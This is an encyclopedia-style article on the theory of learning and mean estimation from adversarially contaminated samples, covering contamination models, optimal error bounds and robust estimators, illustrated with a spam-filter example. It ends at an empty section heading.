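# Theory of learning under adversarial data contamination

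## What does it mean for an adversary to control part of a training sample?

The theory of learning under adversarial data contamination, a branch of statistics and theoretical computer science, studies algorithms that must learn a classifier, or estimate a quantity such as a mean, from a sample in which an adversary has planted, altered or deleted some of the data. Its theorems bound the error that the adversary can force on any algorithm, and the amount of data and computing time an algorithm needs to come close to that bound. Ordinary learning theory assumes that every data point is drawn independently from the distribution of interest. Here, that is true of only part of the sample, and the algorithm's input does not indicate which part.

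Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 1,000 messages, each labeled spam or legitimate. An adversary controls 50 of them, perhaps a spammer who owns some of the mailboxes that supply the data. The contamination rate, η, is 50/1,000 = 0.05. The company wants a filter that works on uncorrupted future mail, so it measures the filter's error on the clean distribution, not on the sample it received. The theorems depend on what control includes, such as whether the adversary can delete messages, choose which 50 to corrupt, or read the other 950 first.

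### Learning from a clean sample

The usual starting point is the model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys. A learner, the field's word for a learning algorithm, receives n independent draws x from a distribution P, each with its correct label c(x). The rule c is unknown but belongs to a known class C. The learner returns a classifier h, and it PAC-learns C if, for every rule c in C and every distribution P, with probability at least 1−δ,

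Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ ε, where x is a fresh draw from P.

For a finite class C, any classifier in C that agrees with the whole sample meets this standard once n reaches (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)). For example, 20 yes-or-no features give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules such as "contains a link, and comes from an unknown sender, and does not name the recipient". For an error of 2.5 per cent (ε = 0.025) and δ = 0.05, the formula gives n = 999, so a clean sample of 1,000 messages is enough.

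Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can label any three points that are not on one line in all eight ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so d = 3. For linear classifiers on data with D coordinates, d = D + 1. In the sample size, d roughly replaces ln|C|.

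Everything above concerns the realizable case, in which some rule in C labels every example correctly. In agnostic learning, the pairs (x, y) come from an arbitrary distribution, and perhaps no rule in C fits them. Let OPT be the smallest error that any rule in C achieves. The learner must then reach error at most OPT + ε. From here on, ε is this excess error and η is the corrupted fraction. Much of the statistical literature uses ε for the corrupted fraction and d for the number of coordinates, which can confuse readers of both literatures.

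Once 50 messages are corrupt, there may be no rule that agrees with the whole sample. The natural substitute is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule in C that makes the fewest mistakes on it. Finding that rule can take exponential time, so some theorems assume an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns it in one step.

Two restrictions on the problem recur in later results. Fixed-distribution learning requires the learner to succeed for only one distribution of inputs, such as the uniform or the Gaussian, which it knows or can sample without corruption. The company would be in this position if it had unlimited unlabelled mail from a trusted server and had to worry only about the labelled 1,000. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm sees approximate probabilities instead of individual messages. It submits a yes-or-no property φ(x, y) and a tolerance τ, and receives a number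 within τ of the true probability that φ holds. For example, it might request, to within 0.01, the share of all mail that mentions a prize and carries the label "spam". Michael Kearns introduced these algorithms to cope with randomly flipped labels. They have since become a tool for lower bounds, because theorists can prove that certain problems need too many queries without relying on unproven assumptions about computational hardness.

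The last tool is a distance between distributions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

d_TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

Equivalently, the total variation distance between P and Q is the smallest probability that x and x′ differ, over all ways of drawing x from P and x′ from Q jointly. So a distance of 0.05 means that someone could turn draws from P into draws from Q by changing one message in twenty on average. It also means that the answer to any statistical query differs by at most 0.05 between P and Q.

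### What each adversary may do

In Huber contamination, the adversary can only add examples. The company receives 1,000 independent draws from the mixture (1−η)P + ηN, where P is the distribution of real mail and N is any distribution the adversary chose beforehand, such as newsletters labelled as spam. The number of planted messages is random, usually between 36 and 64 when η = 0.05, and the rest are a random sample of real mail.

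Total variation contamination also lets the adversary remove part of the honest distribution. The adversary replaces P by any distribution within total variation distance η of it, and the company draws its 1,000 messages from that. Suppose 4 per cent of all mail announces a lottery win. This adversary can replace all of those messages with something else. A Huber adversary cannot, because about 38 of the roughly 950 honest messages will still announce a lottery win, whatever N contains. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, therefore rank total variation contamination as strictly stronger than Huber's. In a purely subtractive version, the adversary deletes up to a fraction η of the distribution and adds nothing.

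Both of these adversaries are oblivious, meaning that they commit to the corruption before anyone draws the sample. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first. Malicious noise falls between the two. Messages arrive one at a time, and with probability η the adversary supplies any message with any label. Otherwise, the company gets an honest message with its correct label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assume that the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. It does not know the future draws and, most importantly, cannot choose which messages to replace, so it can overwrite only about two of 40 lottery messages. Because the chance of replacement does not depend on a message's content, the honest examples remain a fair sample of P, and malicious noise can be thought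 of as adding bad examples to that sample.

Strong contamination removes these limits. The adversary reads an entire clean sample of 1,000 labelled messages, then replaces any 50 with others it writes. It can delete all 40 lottery messages and still have ten changes left. The remaining 950 messages are all genuine, but they are no longer a fair sample of genuine mail, because the adversary chose which ones to keep. Learning theorists call this model nasty noise, and other authors call it bounded contamination. The original definition of nasty noise differs slightly, in that the number of changes follows a binomial distribution with mean ηn instead of being capped at ηn.

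*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate model, strong malicious noise, in its proofs. The adversary sees the whole sample before it changes anything, but random coin flips still determine which examples it may overwrite. Under strong contamination, the adversary also chooses which examples to overwrite.

Some adversaries can change labels but not texts. Under agnostic noise, the adversary fixes a second rule g that disagrees with c on at most a fraction η of the mail, and every message x arrives with the label g(x). In the adaptive version, nasty classification noise, the adversary reads the 1,000 messages and then flips any 50 labels. Learning under agnostic noise is agnostic learning with OPT ≤ η, because c itself errs on at most a fraction η of the labels. However, an agnostic learner tries to match the labels as they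 arrive, including the corrupted ones, while a robust learner tries to match c. A hypothesis's error on the labels can differ from its error against c by up to η. Random label flips are a far milder condition, because no adversary chooses which labels to flip.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Gregory Valiant, 2026) describes most of these models with one formula. It assigns a number ρ(x, x′) to changing a data point x into x′ and requires the average of these numbers over the sample to be at most 1. In strong contamination, ρ is 1/η for every change. In the example, 1/η is 20 and the total over 1,000 messages can be at most 1,000, so the adversary can change 50 messages. Setting ρ to infinity forbids a change. Label-only corruption sets ρ to 20 for flipping a label and to infinity for any change to a message's text. Subtractive contamination sets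 ρ to 20 for deleting a message and to infinity for every other change. The same ρ applies to the oblivious adversary, but the average is taken over the distribution, before the sample is drawn.

| Model | Other names | Permitted changes | Picks the points? | Sees the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | additive contamination | add | no | no |
| Total variation contamination | TV noise; general, non-adaptive contamination | add, remove, relabel | kinds of point, not single ones | no |
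| Malicious noise | none in common use | add | no | earlier points only |
| Strong contamination | nasty noise; bounded contamination | add, remove, relabel | yes | yes |
| Agnostic noise | oblivious label noise | relabel | kinds of point, not single ones | no |
| Nasty classification noise | adaptive label noise | relabel | yes | yes |

How much these distinctions matter depends on the learner's resources. With unlimited computing time, they matter little for classification because, as Blanc and colleagues point out, exhaustive search for the rule with the fewest mistakes reduces the error to a constant multiple of η under both malicious and nasty noise, for every class of finite VC dimension. Blanc and Valiant also prove that an algorithm can neutralise the adversary's advantage from seeing the sample first by using a polynomially larger sample. Whether the adversary can choose which examples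 to corrupt can matter a great deal when the learner must run in polynomial time.

Every adversary in the table tries to raise the filter's average error over future mail. An instance-targeted adversary only wants the filter to pass one particular test message that it knows in advance, such as a fake invoice that it will send next Monday. It may have any of the powers above. It can succeed even against a filter with an error of 1 per cent, if the fake invoice falls within that 1 per cent. Clean-label poisoning restricts the adversary's means. The adversary may write its 50 messages as it likes, but each must carry the label that the true rule c gives it, so a human who checked the labels would find nothing wrong.

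### Two traditions

Statisticians studied the problem first. John Tukey surveyed sampling from contaminated distributions in 1960, and Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964) developed a theory for contaminated normal distributions, using estimators intermediate between the sample mean and the sample median. This work was concerned more with models that are only approximately true than with adversaries. The sample mean is the best estimator for Gaussian data, but a single extreme value can make it very inaccurate.

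Computer scientists started with classification. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) allowed arbitrary errors in his own model and suspected that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li confirmed this suspicion with theorems in a 1988 conference paper and a 1993 journal version. Their examples of error sources were a faulty teacher training an expert system and unreliable transmission equipment. They assumed worst-case errors because Valiant's model assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, so it would be odd to assume that the errors have a convenient form. They also mentioned a stronger adversary that could modify a fixed fraction of the whole sample, with bursts of transmission errors in mind.

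A decade later, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz fully defined and named such an adversary in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999; journal version 2002) and proved the first general results about it.

For a long time the two lines had little to do with each other. Statisticians knew what accuracy was possible but often had no practical way to reach it in high dimensions. Tukey's 1975 generalisation of the median estimates the mean of a spherical Gaussian well in any number of dimensions, but it is NP-hard to compute in general, and Diakonikolas and Kane report similar hardness for essentially all the classical robust estimators. The fast methods tolerated only a negligible fraction of outliers as D grew. In 2016 two groups (Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart; Lai, Rao and Vempala) applied the computer scientists' standard of efficiency to the statisticians' problem and found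 the first polynomial-time algorithms that estimate high-dimensional means and covariances despite a constant fraction of corrupted points.

Later work usually uses the strong contamination model, which is nasty noise applied to unlabeled data. The practical motives are natural outliers in biological data and deliberate poisoning of machine-learning systems. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) describes the same shift in statistics, from results for few dimensions and very large samples to finite-sample guarantees in many dimensions. Most of those guarantees concern the estimate itself. Statisticians have paid considerably less attention to confidence sets, which an analyst with contaminated data can use to judge how far off the estimate may be.

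## How much error must any classifier suffer when part of its sample is corrupted?

Suppose the adversary now controls a tenth of the company's 1,000 training messages (η = 0.1). More computing time cannot bring the filter's error close to zero, and neither can more data, because the adversary would corrupt a tenth of that too. In several adversarial models, as Blanc and colleagues note, the contamination rate is essentially a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm. The exact minimum depends on what the adversary may do and on whether the filter must give each message a fixed label or may choose labels using randomness. Theorists had found the minimum for fixed labels by 2002, but the minimum for randomized filters was unknown until April 2026, when Blanc (2026) worked it out for the main models in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*.

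### Two worlds that produce the same data

The basic lower bounds use what Kearns and Li call the method of induced distributions. Suppose two rules, c₀ and c₁, agree on every message except x*, which is legitimate under c₀ and spam under c₁. If the adversary can give the corrupted sample exactly the same distribution under both rules, the learner cannot tell which rule is true, however many messages it collects.

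Bshouty and colleagues applied the idea to strong contamination. Let x* make up 20 per cent of real mail, which is 2η. The clean sample then contains about 200 copies of x*, all correctly labelled. The adversary tosses a fair coin for each copy and reverses the label on heads. It therefore changes each message in the sample with probability 0.2 × ½ = 0.1, which is the contamination rate. In both worlds the learner receives about 800 other messages with correct labels and about 200 copies of x* whose labels are equally likely to be right or wrong.

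A filter with fixed labels must call x* either spam or legitimate. Whichever it chooses, it misclassifies 20 per cent of all mail in one of the two worlds. If the learner picked the label at random, the resulting filter would still have an error of 0.2 half the time.

Now suppose the filter labels x* at random, independently calling it spam with probability q each time it arrives. Its error is 0.2q if x* is legitimate and 0.2(1−q) if x* is spam. These add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more, and q = ½ makes both equal to 0.1. In general, a filter that gives x* a fixed label has error at least 2η in one of the two worlds, and any filter, randomized or not, has error at least η in one of them.

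Because this adversary changed only labels, the bounds also hold under nasty classification noise. They hold even for a company that knows P exactly, because real mail has the same distribution P in both worlds. They also hold under agnostic noise, as long as the adversary's substitute rule may label x* at random.

Under malicious noise the adversary cannot alter honest copies of x*, so it has to match them with planted ones. Let x* make up a share p of real mail. An arriving message is an honest copy of x* with probability (1−η)p, and a planted copy with the wrong label with probability η. The two worlds look identical when these probabilities are equal, which gives p = η/(1−η), or about 0.111 for η = 0.1. A classifier that always gives x* the same label then has error of about 0.111 in one world, and one that labels x* by a coin toss has error of about 0.056 in both.

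The learner receives the same data as before: about 800 ordinary messages and 100 copies of x* with each label. The bound is lower because x* is rarer in real mail. The strong adversary could turn correctly labelled copies into wrongly labelled ones, whereas the malicious adversary could only add wrongly labelled copies.

Kearns and Li stated their result the other way round. They fixed the error that the company will accept and looked for the highest contamination rate at which any learner can achieve it. Write ε, for the moment, for the whole error allowed, as in Valiant's noise-free model. Solving η/(1−η) = ε gives

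η = ε/(1+ε).

A company that wants an error of at most 0.05 must keep the contamination rate below 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. This limit applies to any class containing two rules that agree on one message and disagree on another.

If each label were instead flipped at random with probability 0.1, about nine in ten copies of x* would still carry the true label, and the two worlds would be easy to tell apart.

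### Why making the fewest mistakes is enough for fixed labels

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) attains the limits for fixed labels. The true rule c disagrees with the sample only on corrupted messages, of which there are about 100. ERM returns a rule h that makes no more mistakes on the sample than c does, so h makes at most about 100. The learner cannot tell whether those mistakes fall on corrupted messages or honest ones.

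In the worst case under malicious noise, all 100 of h's errors fall on the 900 honest messages, so h misclassifies 100/900 of them, which is η/(1−η) for η = 0.1. The honest messages are a fair sample of P, so h has about the same error on future mail.

Under strong contamination, the fair sample is the original 1,000 messages, including the 100 that the adversary removed. On that sample, h may misclassify 100 of the 900 that remain, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that it may also misclassify all 100 that the adversary removed. That makes 200 mistakes in 1,000, or 2η. If the adversary can change only labels, h can still make up to 200 mistakes, because it disagrees with at most 100 of the received labels, and at most 100 of the received labels disagree with c.

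These arguments are about mistakes on a sample. They carry over to future mail, with an excess error of at most ε, when the number of messages is of order d/ε². If the company accepts an error of 1.01 times the optimal error plus ε, a number of messages of order d/ε is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

ERM needs many examples when the noise rate is close to the limit. Let ε again be the whole error allowed under malicious noise, and let Δ = ε/(1+ε) − η be the gap between the highest tolerable noise rate and the actual rate η. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, ERM needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples when Δ is small compared with ε. With η = 0.1, lowering the allowed error from 0.13 to 0.12 raises this quantity from about 570d to about 2,350d. For the class of all subsets of d elements, the paper also gives an algorithm whose sample size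 matches a general lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so some of the examples ERM needs are due to ERM itself and not to the adversary. From here on, ε is the excess error again.

### Filters that toss coins

Kearns and Li remarked that all their results also hold for randomised hypotheses, which output a probability for each label. The remark is too strong for the bound η/(1−η), because guessing the label of x* by coin toss halves the worst-case error.

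Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) that no learner can guarantee error below ½·η/(1−η) under malicious noise. They could approach this bound with a sample larger than the whole set of possible inputs, which lets the learner memorise labels. With a sample proportional to d, they reached only 6/7 of η/(1−η), or 0.095 when η = 0.1. Even that algorithm had to solve what they called a "challenging combinatorial problem", and it was not clear that an ERM oracle would help. They left open whether a sample of reasonable size could achieve the optimal factor of ½.

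Blanc proved that a learner can achieve an error of at most ½·η/(1−η) + ε under malicious noise, for every class of VC dimension d, with a sample of order d/ε². The proof uses a linear loss function, the minimax lemma, and a mixture of majority votes.

The loss function deals with the fact that the learner does not know which messages are honest. Write +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate, and let h(x), a number between −1 and 1, mean that the filter calls x spam with probability (1+h(x))/2. For each candidate rule c, define ℓ(c, h) as the average over the received sample of

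c(x)y·(2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y.

When c agrees with the received label y, this expression equals four times the probability that the filter gets y wrong, and when c disagrees, it equals −2. So ℓ(c, h) ≤ 0 means the filter's expected number of mistakes on the messages where c agrees with the label is at most half the number of messages where c disagrees.

A filter that satisfies this condition for every c in the class also satisfies it for the true rule, which misclassifies at most 100 messages. The filter therefore makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the 900 honest messages, an expected error rate of at most 50/900 ≈ 0.056, which is ½·η/(1−η). The condition does not contain η, so the learner does not need to know the contamination rate.

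To show that such a filter exists, Blanc treats the problem as a game in which the company picks a filter and an opponent picks the rule with the largest loss. The loss is linear in both choices, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the company can do as well by moving first as by moving second, provided that both players may randomise. Blanc therefore only has to find, for each probability distribution μ over rules, a filter whose average loss against μ is at most zero.

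Let m be the average vote of the rules on a message, weighted by μ and counted as +1 or −1. A filter that depends only on this vote, h = g(m), works if

2m/(1+m) ≤ g(m) ≤ 2m/(1−m).

If the rules split evenly on a message, the filter must call it spam with a probability of 50 per cent. If 55 per cent of them call it spam, then m = 0.1, and the filter must call it spam with a probability between 59.1 and 61.1 per cent. If 75 per cent do, the probability must be at least 83.3 per cent. In both uneven cases, the filter must choose the majority's label with a probability higher than the majority's share of the rules.

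The last step is to keep the filter simple, because a sufficiently complicated one could meet the condition on the sample by memorising it and still do badly on new mail. With probability 16/19, Blanc's filter draws seven rules at random from μ and takes their majority vote. Otherwise it follows a single rule drawn from μ. When 55 per cent of the rules say spam, the filter says spam 59.9 per cent of the time, which is inside the permitted range. When the rules are split nearly evenly, the filter has to double the lean m exactly. A five-rule vote multiplies m by only 1.875 and a seven-rule vote by about 2.19, so mixing in single draws brings the seven-rule factor down to 2. Majorities of seven rules from C have a VC dimension of at most a constant times d, which is why a sample proportional to d is enough.

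An ERM oracle is enough to find the filter. The algorithm starts with any rule, calls the oracle to find the rule with the largest loss against the current filter, and mixes that rule into μ. Each call solves a weighted ERM problem, in which a message counts up to three times as much if the current filter gets its label wrong. The loop takes on the order of 1/ε rounds.

### Strong contamination and the distribution of inputs

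The same filter improves on 2η under strong contamination. It makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the 900 surviving messages and may misclassify all 100 that the adversary removed, for a total of at most 150 in 1,000, or 3η/2. Blanc and colleagues had shown that any learner with error τ under malicious noise can be converted into one with error about τ(1−η) + η under strong contamination, and had asked whether the added η could shrink. Substituting τ = ½·η/(1−η) into their formula also gives 3η/2.

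Blanc proved that no learner can improve on 3η/2 without information about the distribution of inputs. In his construction, the adversary hides which messages are common. Suppose η = 0.1 and the class can label 1,001 different messages in every possible way. In real mail, a message u makes up about 10 per cent, another message v makes up 10 per cent, and the other 999 make up about 0.08 per cent each. The adversary picks v at random and replaces nearly all the genuine copies of it with wrongly labelled copies of u. It reverses the labels on the rest, leaving just enough copies of v for it to look like one of the 999.

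In the learner's sample, the message u makes up 20 per cent and has evenly split labels. Each of the other 1,000 messages appears about equally often, and its label never varies. Exactly one of them has the wrong label. That message makes up a tenth of real mail, but nothing in the sample indicates which one it is.

The learner can do no better at u than toss a coin, which adds 0.05 to its error. At the other messages it does best to trust every label, which adds 0.1 at v, for a total of 0.15. If it reversed all the labels to catch v, it would misclassify 80 per cent of mail. The same calculation gives a bound of 3η/2 for any η up to ⅓, where the bound reaches ½, the error of a filter that tosses a coin for everything. The bound holds up to a correction of order 1/d, so it applies fully only to classes of large VC dimension d. The adversary need not see the sample, since it only replaces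 one distribution with another.

A company that knows P would not be deceived, because it would notice that v makes up only 0.08 per cent of the sample instead of the expected 10 per cent. The few remaining labels on v would give it almost no information about the correct label, so its filter would toss a coin there too. The error would be 0.05 at u and 0.05 at v, or 0.1 in total.

Blanc's learner for a known distribution applies this kind of check to every candidate rule. For a rule c and a set F of messages, it computes

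Pr[c(x) ≠ y or x is in F] in the sample, minus Pr[x is in F] under P.

If c is the true rule and the sample is clean, no label disagrees with c and the share of F is about right, so the difference is close to zero. Changing one message in 1,000 can raise it by at most 0.001. So if c is the true rule, a difference of 0.08 means the adversary changed at least about 80 messages. The learner takes the largest difference over a suitable family of sets, which may be random. Klivans and colleagues call the result a corruption certificate for c.

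The minimax lemma then gives a single filter whose error against every rule is at most that rule's certificate plus ε. The adversary changed only a fraction η of the sample, so the true rule's certificate is at most about η. The filter's error is therefore at most about η + ε, which matches the lower bound from the two worlds.

The learner can use the corrupted sample and a somewhat larger set of unlabelled messages from a trusted source instead of a full description of P. In the running example, those messages lower the best possible error from 0.15 to 0.1. Blanc's search for the filter takes a very long time even with an ERM oracle, but Klivans and colleagues have since found a polynomial-time version that uses one.

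Under label-only corruption, a learner can reach η + ε without knowing P, because the adversary doesn't change the texts, so they remain a fair sample. Blanc's loss function for this case requires the filter's error against each rule c to be at most the share of received labels that c gets wrong, plus ε. Under agnostic noise, this requirement is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition that researchers on algorithmic fairness use to make a predictor's average output match the average outcome within each of many groups. Here, multiaccuracy means that the average of c(x)(y − h(x)) is at most 2ε for every c.

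Randomization would not help an agnostic learner, which only has to match the labels it is given, because ERM already achieves the optimal error of about η on that task.

The table gives the optimal errors, with the values for η = 0.1 in brackets. The sample sizes are for Blanc's randomised learners and leave out constants and the dependence on the failure probability δ.

| Model | Best error with fixed labels | Best error with coin tosses | Order of sample size for excess error ε |
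|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1−η) (0.111) | ½·η/(1−η) (0.056) | d/ε² |
| Strong contamination, unknown input distribution | 2η (0.2) | 3η/2 (0.15) | d/ε² |
| Strong contamination, known input distribution | 2η (0.2) | η (0.1) | d/ε² labelled; if P is known only from samples, also d/ε⁴ trusted unlabelled, up to logarithms |
| Agnostic noise and nasty classification noise | 2η (0.2) | η (0.1) | d/ε⁴, up to logarithms |

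### What a randomised filter has to look like

ERM is a proper learner, which means it returns a rule from the class C. The natural randomised counterpart would draw a rule from C at random for each message. Blanc proved that no learner that predicts this way can match the optimal errors, even when d = 1.

Suppose there are ten possible messages, each rule in C marks exactly one of them as spam, and η = 0.1. The learner receives all ten messages equally often, all labeled "legitimate". A mixture of rules from C spreads a total weight of 1 over the ten messages, so some message i has a weight of at most 0.1. Suppose that i is the true spam message, that real mail consists only of the other nine, and that the malicious adversary planted every copy of i. The mixture marks one of those nine as spam with probability at least 0.9, and each makes up 1/9 of real mail, so the mixture's error is at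 least 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, compared with the optimal 0.056.

If all ten messages are instead equally common in real mail, the adversary can produce the same sample by changing the labels on i. The mixture then has error at least 0.18, while a filter that marks every message legitimate has error 0.1. No rule in C does this, but the majority vote of any three different rules in C does.

With fixed labels, the company also does not need to know which adversary it faces, because ERM is optimal for malicious noise, strong contamination and label-only corruption. Randomised filters lose this advantage, since Blanc showed that no single randomised learner can be optimal for both malicious noise and label-only corruption.

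Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 300 copies of x*, 200 labeled "spam" and 100 labeled "legitimate". Under malicious noise at rate 0.1, the adversary may have planted the 100 copies labeled "legitimate", and the optimal guarantee then requires the filter to call x* spam at least three-quarters of the time. Under label-only corruption at rate 0.2, the adversary may have flipped the labels of the 200 copies labeled "spam", and the optimal guarantee then requires the filter to call x* spam at most two-thirds of the time. No filter can meet both requirements, but the learner for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise. Its error is at most 3η/2 + ε under strong contamination, and therefore also under label-only corruption. This bound is still better than any fixed-label learner can guarantee.

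A company that needs its filter to treat the same message the same way every time can still get nearly the lower error if no single message makes up much of the mail. In the two-worlds argument, c₀ and c₁ differed on one message that made up 20 per cent of mail. Suppose instead that they differ on 2,000 messages, each of which makes up 0.01 per cent. The filter can toss one coin for each of these messages and keep the result permanently. About half of the 2,000 labels will be wrong, so the error will be about 0.1, usually within half a percentage point. Blanc shows that, in general, this conversion adds an error of order √(p·ln(1/δ)), where p is the share of the most common message. The filter can compute the coin tosses from a short random seed instead of storing them.

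## How accurately can a mean be estimated from contaminated data?

Contaminated data can make the error in an estimated mean arbitrarily large, whereas a classifier's error is at most 1. Suppose the company records the length of each message on a logarithmic scale, rescaled so that the honest values follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ. If the adversary replaces one of 1,000 values with 1,000,000, the sample mean moves by about 1,000. The median, the middle value of the sample, moves only to a neighbouring value, typically about 0.0025 away, however large the planted value is.

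### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the sample that an adversary must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For 1,000 values, it is 1/1,000 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. Frank Hampel introduced the concept in work from 1968 and 1971, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983.

No estimator can have a breakdown point above 1/2 if it is translation-equivariant, which means that adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. Given 1,000 values, an adversary can either add c to values 1 to 500, producing sample A, or subtract c from values 501 to 1,000, producing sample B. Every value in A is exactly c larger than its counterpart in B, so the two estimates must differ by c. At least one of them is therefore c/2 or more away from the original estimate, and the adversary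 can make c as large as it likes. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove a general form of this bound. They illustrate it with a sample of six values in which nothing shows which three are genuine: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, and the same three numbers with a large λ added.

The bound holds only for equivariant estimators. An estimator that always returns 0 has a breakdown point of 1, and so does any estimator clipped to a bounded range known to contain θ. Clipping is sensible, but the estimate can still be wrong by as much as the width of the range.

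Many estimators have the same breakdown point as the median, 1/2, because the breakdown point depends only on whether an adversary can push the estimate to infinity. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that these include any estimator that minimises a sum of symmetric losses whose slope is increasing and bounded. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, consider the usual definition too pessimistic and instead count the replacements needed to move an estimate by a chosen amount. For 1,000 normally distributed values, an adversary must replace about 99 of the smallest values with very large ones to raise the median by 0.25, but only one to raise the mean by the same amount.

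### The error that more data cannot remove

Under Huber contamination with η = 0.1, the median is most wrong when all the planted values lie far to one side. Suppose they are all very large and the sample is so big that random fluctuations do not matter. Half of all the data must lie below the median, and all of that half is honest, so the median exceeds θ by the number b that solves 0.9·Φ(b) = 0.5, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below b. In general,

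b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−η))),

which is about 0.14 for η = 0.1.

No estimator has a smaller worst-case error. Diakonikolas and Kane use a two-worlds argument, like the one for classifiers, to prove that the error is at least of order η. For normal data, the argument gives the exact constant. The mean θ is 0 in one world and Δ in the other. Taking the higher of the two bell curves at every point gives an outline whose area is 1 plus the total variation distance between the curves. If that distance is η/(1−η), or 0.111, the outline has area 1.111, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives a probability distribution. In either world, this distribution contains 0.9 times the honest bell curve, and the adversary can supply the rest. The company therefore receives data from the same distribution in both worlds, and no estimate can be closer than Δ/2 to both means.

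The total variation distance between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means Δ apart is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to η/(1−η) gives Δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−η))), which is exactly the median's worst-case error.

Under strong contamination, the adversary can also delete the smallest tenth of the values. The median then rises until Φ(b) − 0.1 = 0.5, so b = Φ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.25. The lower bound rises by the same amount. If the two worlds' distributions are 2η apart, the adversary can turn either one into their average, which is at distance η from both. Setting 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1 = 0.2 gives Δ/2 of about 0.25.

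These errors don't shrink as the sample grows. With clean data, the standard error of the mean is 1/√n, which is 0.14 at about 51 values and 0.25 at about 16. In the worst case, a million values with a tenth of them under a strong adversary's control give an estimate of θ about as accurate as one from 16 clean values. This may change if the adversary is restricted. In linear regression where contamination affects only the noise in the response, estimates of the coefficients can keep getting more accurate with more data, even when η is close to 1, according to *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025).

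### Many dimensions

Now suppose the company measures D = 400 independent quantities per message, each normal with variance 1, and wants to estimate all 400 means. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true vectors of means.

The simplest approach is to take the median of each coordinate separately. A Huber adversary can plant messages that are extreme in all 400 coordinates, so the same 10 per cent of the data shifts every median by 0.14. The total error is 0.14 × √400 = 2.8.

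The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, does little better. Each message pulls this point toward itself with the same force. If all the planted messages lie far away in one direction, they pull with a combined force of 0.1. The honest messages lie about √D = 20 from their mean, so when the point is r away from that mean, they pull it back with a force of about 0.9r/20. The forces balance at r ≈ 2.2. In both cases, the error grows in proportion to η√D.

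An error of 2.8 should be easy to notice, because if the company projects its messages onto the line through the true mean and the coordinate-wise median, it gets one normal variable with variance 1, and the median along that line is off by at most 0.14. John Tukey's median uses projections in every direction. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it.

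In clean normal data, every hyperplane through the mean has half the data on each side. After Huber contamination with η = 0.1, at least 0.45 of the data remains on each side, so the deepest point, Tukey's median, must have a depth of at least 0.45. Take a point at distance r from the true mean and the hyperplane through it perpendicular to the line joining it to the mean. Clean data beyond this hyperplane makes up 0.9(1−Φ(r)) of the whole dataset, and planted data makes up at most 0.1. The total falls below 0.45 once r exceeds 0.28, so Tukey's median is within 0.28 of the true mean in any dimension D, provided the sample is large enough.

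For general η, the condition is Φ(r) ≤ ½ + η/(1−η). The right-hand side reaches 1 at η = ⅓, and from there on the argument gives no bound. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, note that ⅓ is also the highest breakdown point of Tukey's median. They prove that for η < 1/5 its error is of order

√(D/n) + η,

and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The term √(D/n) is the usual error on clean data. The coordinate-wise median has error of order √D·(1/√n + η). With D = 400 and n = 40,000, contamination starts to affect the order of its error at about √n = 200 planted messages. For Tukey's median, the corresponding number is √(nD) = 4,000, again up to constants.

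Chen and colleagues extend the idea to the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the 400 quantities and the relations between them. A single outlier can ruin the usual sample covariance. For normal data with mean zero, half of the squared projections onto any direction are below 0.455 times the variance in that direction. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the matrix whose value in each direction comes closest to splitting the squared projections in half, then divide it by 0.455. The error in the variance along the worst direction is again of order √(D/n) + η, the best possible order.

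Both estimators are mainly of theoretical interest, because they take too long to compute in high dimensions. Chen and colleagues recommend their covariance estimator in practice only for up to about ten dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe another estimator with error of order η. It takes medians along a grid of directions and combines them by linear programming, but the number of directions grows exponentially with D. Newer estimators run in polynomial time.

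### The price of heavy tails

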